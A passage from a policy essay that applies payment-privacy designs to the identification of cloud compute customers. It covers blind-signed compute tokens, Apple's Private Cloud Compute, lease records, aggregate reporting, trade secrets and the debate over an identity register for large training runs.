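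The identified route also complements advance declarations. The providers' reports give the authority a list of firms that could be training a very large model, and the declarations show which of them plan to. If a firm on the list had declared nothing, the authority could ask why. The authority would also receive all three orders in the example and could add them up itself, so the rival providers would not have to share customer data with each other.

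## Dividing knowledge of identity between cloud providers and regulators

Declared totals and identified orders are useful only if somebody knows who the customer is, and the payment designs differ on who, if anyone, should know. In Tourbillon, nobody can connect a payer with a payment. With the vouchers and the online digital euro, the user's payment firm knows the name and the central bank does not. To apply either rule to computing, a regulator has to decide which party to a chip rental corresponds to which party to a payment, and there is more than one reasonable way to match them.

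### Three ways to assign the roles

| Payment role | Following the money | Following the account | Following the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider |
| Payee | Cloud provider | No equivalent | Customer |
| Intermediary | The provider's bank | Cloud provider | No equivalent |
| Central authority | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Party that Tourbillon's rule would hide | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider |

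A cloud provider is like a shop in that customers pay it to rent chips, but it is also like a payment firm, because it holds the customer's account, meters what goes through it and can cut it off. Heim and colleagues have the second comparison in mind when they call the provider an intermediary between AI companies and regulators. Unlike a payment, though, rented computing has no payee, because the customer isn't sending it to anyone else.

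Tourbillon's rule could also be applied to the computing, which flows from the provider to the customer, instead of to the money. Tourbillon identifies payees because they receive what the authorities worry about, such as extortion money. With AI, the worry is about who receives a very large amount of computing. The rule would then identify the customer and hide the cloud provider. Hiding the provider would protect nobody, since customers know whom they rent from and large data centres are hard to hide.

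### The party that Tourbillon hides

If the customer is the payer, Tourbillon's payer anonymity conceals who bought the computing, which is what a regulator wants to know. Learning only that a well-known cloud company sold a lot of computing in March would be of little use to the regulator.

In Tourbillon, banks identify their own customers, and the system hides only the link between withdrawing money and spending it. A compute scheme could similarly separate identification from rental, so that small users could rent chips without giving the cloud provider their names.

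Suppose an issuer independent of the cloud companies checks Alice's identity once, then lets her draw 100 tokens a month, each good for 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 70 hours on an H100. The issuer signs the tokens blind, as the central bank does in Tourbillon, so it cannot recognise them later. Alice rents eight H100s for a weekend, which uses 384 chip-hours, and hands over six tokens. The provider checks the signatures and makes sure the tokens are not on a list of spent ones. It learns that an eligible customer is within the limit, and the issuer never learns where or when she used the tokens.

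Her monthly allowance of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would cost about $14,000 at $2 an hour, which is plenty for a student or a small research group. To secretly train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer would need 10,000 people's allowances for a month and would have to use a million tokens in one closely connected cluster, where the provider would almost certainly notice them. A provider could make this even harder by refusing to network anonymous rentals together.

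*Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses similar reasoning in a scheme for storing customers' data, where a large violation would require an impractical number of small users to act together. It adds that inspectors would need to run KYC checks on a sample of these users to confirm that they really are small. The issuer of compute tokens could run such checks because it has the names.

The nearest published proposal is simpler. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, discusses online markets that pool chips from many owners. Each account could come with a limited amount of computing, and users who wanted more would have to give personal information or say what they wanted it for. The proposal doesn't use blind signatures, so the account would link all of a user's jobs, and small users would be pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Kembery also asks what kind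 of privacy these users want. Some may be willing to give their name but not their purpose, and others may have come only for the low prices.

### Blind-signed tokens at Apple

Apple already uses blind-signed tokens to control access to computing. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that an iPhone or Mac passes on to a larger model, such as summarising an email. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. An identity service confirms that a device is eligible and gives it a master token. The device exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens through a relay that hides the device's internet address, then attaches one token to each request. Apple can limit how many tokens a device gets without knowing who sent which request.

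Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on Apple's devices, altered the tokens and found that the system did not always work as described. They could reuse a one-time token between two and five times before it stopped working. If compute tokens had this flaw, a developer who needed 10,000 allowances might manage with 2,000. But a chip rental lasts much longer than an email summary, so a provider would have time to check the list of spent tokens properly before starting the job.

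Tokens copied from one Mac also worked on another. Apple's documentation says its servers check that each one-time token came from the accompanying master token, but in the experiments they did not. Without such a check, users could sell their allowances. But the check reduces privacy, at least in this design, because it depends on an extra number stored with each one-time token, and anyone who has that number and both tokens can tell which requests belong together. Apple limits the risk by sending all three only to the server that processes the request.

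### Bills, contracts and sanctions

Apple does not charge for the service, so it never had to combine its tokens with billing. If Alice pays for her weekend of computing with a bank card, the provider learns her name even if the tokens hide it. She would also need an anonymous way to pay, such as a currency like Tourbillon, but no central bank has issued one. A prepaid card under the EU's €150 exemption from customer checks would buy less than four days on one H100. She would also have to pay in advance, because the provider can't send a payment reminder to a customer it can't identify.

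Contracts cause more trouble, because an anonymous customer suspended for breaking a provider's terms of service could return the next day with new tokens. The provider could not ask the issuer to block that customer, since neither of them can connect the tokens with a person. Providers also have legal duties to police some content. Heim and colleagues mention detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material, and a report that doesn't identify a suspect is much less useful to the police.

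Sanctions and export controls are the hardest case for withholding customers' identities from cloud providers. Morrison Foerster explains that the US remote-access rule also covers later changes in who uses the chips. A data centre that starts with permitted customers therefore has to keep checking who owns its new customers, which it can't do without knowing who they are.

The issuer of compute tokens could supply part of the answer by keeping a separate signing key for customers whose ownership it has checked, much as Tourbillon's central bank has a separate key for each coin value. The provider could confirm from a valid signature that the customer has no parent company in a listed country, without learning the customer's name. If tokens expired after a day or two, a company added to a sanctions list would soon run out. Because all providers would rely on the same issuer, this would also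 help with a problem Ansari describes, in which a customer turned away by one provider goes to another. But the law would have to let providers rely on the issuer instead of making their own checks.

Anonymous rental therefore looks possible for small prepaid jobs, but it requires a new institution that keeps a list of everyone who has enrolled. A rule that exempted small customers entirely would need no such list. The tokens are an improvement only if Alice trusts the issuer, which knows she wants to run jobs, more than the cloud company, which sees them.

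### Cloud companies as keepers of names

The voucher pattern needs no new cryptography. A cloud provider would know all its customers, and the regulator would be told only about the largest. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records, from which regulators could request high-level figures on compute use. The detailed records would stay confidential unless needed for an investigation or court case. Reporting without a request might be required only for large training runs.

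How much this protects small users depends on the regulator's inspection powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have providers log all access under each user's identity, and would let regulators inspect the logs and compare customers with global watchlists. Although the provider would still hold the names, the regulator could in practice look up any user.

Several cloud companies train AI models themselves, whereas payment firms rarely sell the goods their customers buy. These cloud companies could learn from a rival's orders how large its next model will be and roughly when it will be ready. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that cloud customers already want assurance that providers aren't stealing their intellectual property. A reporting rule that made providers ask what each large job was for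 would give them a legal reason to collect more of this information.

A provider may report too little when the customer is its partner. Heim and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the examples of Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Both partners gain from fast progress, so they have unusually strong reasons to agree on false reports. The paper recommends extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. It also suggests learning from financial regulators, who have to supervise companies that run their own banks.

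The 2019 voucher prototype suggests another remedy, since its AML authority is separate from both intermediaries. An independent body could collect the sensitive information, such as the purpose of a large order, and tell the provider only that the customer had passed. This would help a developer that rents from a competitor. It would do little to expose a provider and developer that collude, because their records would agree. To detect that, the authority would have to inspect the data centre or measure what the chips were doing.

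### Records of chip sales and leases

For offline payments, the digital euro drafts limit record-keeping to when money enters or leaves a device. The equivalent events in computing are the sale of a chip and the start and end of a lease. A regulator could use records of these events to identify who controls a lot of computing power, without anyone monitoring the work done in between.

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of advanced AI chips. They point out that governments already track many economic transactions, including cash payments of more than $10,000 to American businesses. But before anyone builds a registry, they want to know how an oppressive government could misuse it and whether small buyers could be exempt.

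The January 2026 US rule on exports to China already creates an entry record of this kind by requiring exporters to submit a list of intended remote users. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must also describe the receiving company's KYC procedures. The list describes plans made before the chips arrive, so it will become outdated as customers come and go.

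A lease record would be more current. In the example with three providers, each lease covers 58,000 H100s for about 20 days. The authority would receive the first record before training started and could use the dates to estimate about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per lease. The authority would not know whether the firm was training a model, serving customers or leaving the chips idle.

An exit record reveals less about the use of chips than about the use of money. When Alice unloads her phone, the missing amount shows roughly what she spent. Chips come back from a lease unchanged, so the exit record gives only the time. A developer that buys its chips may have no exit record for years and could do any number of training runs after a single purchase.

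Recording every lease would also be intrusive, because small customers may start and stop machines many times a day. Recording only leases above a minimum size would avoid this. The limit in the US remote-access rule, about 760 H100s, would exempt almost all small customers, though the provider would have to add up each customer's simultaneous leases.

### Totals without names

Tourbillon's central bank sees how much money is in circulation without seeing who holds it. Cloud providers could likewise report total chip-hours. Heim and colleagues think that governments could use aggregated, anonymised figures to see how demand for computing is growing, find which parts of the economy lack access to it, and help measure its environmental impact.

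These totals would not reveal a large training run. A provider with 100,000 H100s can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, slightly more than a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP requires. The same total could come from one developer or from 10,000 customers using 7,200 chip-hours each. Tourbillon's central bank can accept this uncertainty because it uses the totals to monitor the currency as a whole and leaves the banks to deal with suspicious customers.

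Breaking the total down by customer size would be more informative but less private. If the highest band contained a single customer, the band's total would be that customer's usage. Merging bands until each contained, say, ten customers would prevent this, but it would also hide the runs the regulator cares about.

Totals are more useful as a check on other reports. Suppose the provider names customers responsible for 50 million of its 72 million chip-hours and reports another 10 million in total for small users. The remaining 12 million should be idle time or the provider's own work, and an inspector could ask for evidence of that. The calculation doesn't require any small user's name.

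### Guessing who is behind a large run

If totals reveal too little, a regulator could ask for individual runs under pseudonyms, but these would offer very little protection for the largest runs. Suppose a log shows that customer 4417 used 58,000 H100s at one site for 60 days. At $2 an hour per GPU, that costs about $167 million. Perhaps ten companies would spend that much on one run. If only two of them are known to rent at that site, and one releases a new model three months later, anyone reading the log can identify the customer even though no names have leaked.

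The smaller the anonymity set, the fewer facts it takes to identify a member. If each fact rules out half the remaining candidates, singling out one person among a million takes about 20 facts, while four are enough for one company among ten. There are also fewer candidates than large models, because some developers have trained several.

Changing the pseudonym for every order would not help much, because each order is so unusual. Rounding the figures or delaying their release could keep competitors uncertain for a while, but the regulator itself needs accurate figures in time to act. New pseudonyms help small users more. Thousands of people may rent eight chips for a weekend, and the main risk is that a long series of linked jobs will identify someone, as linked purchases did in the credit card study.

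A developer of the largest models can therefore expect at most confidentiality. A few officials would know its name, and they would face legal penalties for revealing it.

### Personal privacy and trade secrets

Confidentiality may be all that such a developer needs. Sastry and colleagues report that leading AI companies increasingly keep their training compute secret, partly because the figure would show competitors how much they must invest to catch up. This trade secret loses much of its value once everyone moves on to larger models. But if Alice trains a small model on her own medical records, what her jobs reveal about her could be as sensitive in ten years as it is today.

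EU data protection law makes a similar distinction. Heim and colleagues note that it protects individuals' personal data and usually puts fewer limits on information about companies. This makes a register of large developers easier to justify than one of everyone who rents a chip. The distinction is not always clear, since information about a one-person company can also be about its owner, and a corporate customer's data may be about thousands of people.

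Trade secrets still deserve protection, because spies would want the regulator's files. Sastry and colleagues warn that whoever collected reports from all the leading developers would have a unique view of the state of the technology. Even an employee who left the regulator for one of the companies could take valuable knowledge with them. A leak might help other companies or countries catch up, which could increase the risks that reporting was meant to reduce.

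One way to limit the damage is to give the regulator answers instead of data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The institute's questions about biology and Anthropic's model were both treated as secret. Both went into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that runs only code approved by both parties. The institute got its results without seeing the model's weights or showing Anthropic the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

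The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of questions, so it put no real secrets at risk. Beers and Toner say that the largest models would require significant engineering work. The trial tested a model's answers, not its training compute. A regulator might one day use a similar arrangement to learn only whether a run had passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but somebody would have to verify the figures entered into the enclave, and the arrangement would protect the developer's secrets rather than its identity.

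### One missed payment and one missed run

A system can let many small payments go unseen because each does limited harm. Suppose checks catch 95% of what they should. If launderers make 10,000 payments of €5,000, €2.5 million of the €50 million gets through, and laundering remains risky. If developers carry out 20 very large training runs in a year, the same checks miss one on average. If the resulting model is dangerous, its developer could already have made copies that a fine would not recover.

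Sastry and colleagues would limit compute controls to risks of this kind, where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They note that policymakers have preferred to penalize most other harms after they occur. Their argument supports identifying the developers of very large runs in advance.

The contrast has limits. A small payment can also do terrible harm, for example by funding a cheap terrorist attack. Most large training runs produce commercial products from well-known companies, and missing the paperwork for one of them would do the public little harm. A missed run matters most when the developer is unknown or has something to hide, and such a developer is the least likely to file an honest declaration.

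### The case against an identity register, and the case for one

Civil libertarians can argue that because computing is now part of almost everything people do, a register of who computes would partly be a register of who is researching, writing or organising. Kembery cites the philosophical argument that people have a right to control what they reveal about themselves, and that reducing this control without good reason violates that right. Governments also use the access they have. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts under a foreign surveillance law, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A single change to the threshold could extend a register built for ten developers to ten million users.

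Regulators can answer that they are asking for very little, since no consumer or university laboratory could afford a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Somebody who spends that much on a technology with possibly catastrophic risks has a weak claim to anonymity. If a model does cause harm, investigators need to know quickly who is running it and which provider can shut it down. Having to unseal a record or search through tokens first would delay them.

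These arguments are compatible as long as the threshold stays high, but better algorithms will give regulators a reason to lower it. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years, which would cost roughly $1 million at $2 an hour. A regulator that lowered the threshold to keep track of the same capabilities would soon be collecting the names of ordinary start-ups. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls and dealing with dangerous small models by other means. That would keep the register short, but some models the regulator once wanted to know about would no longer appear in it.
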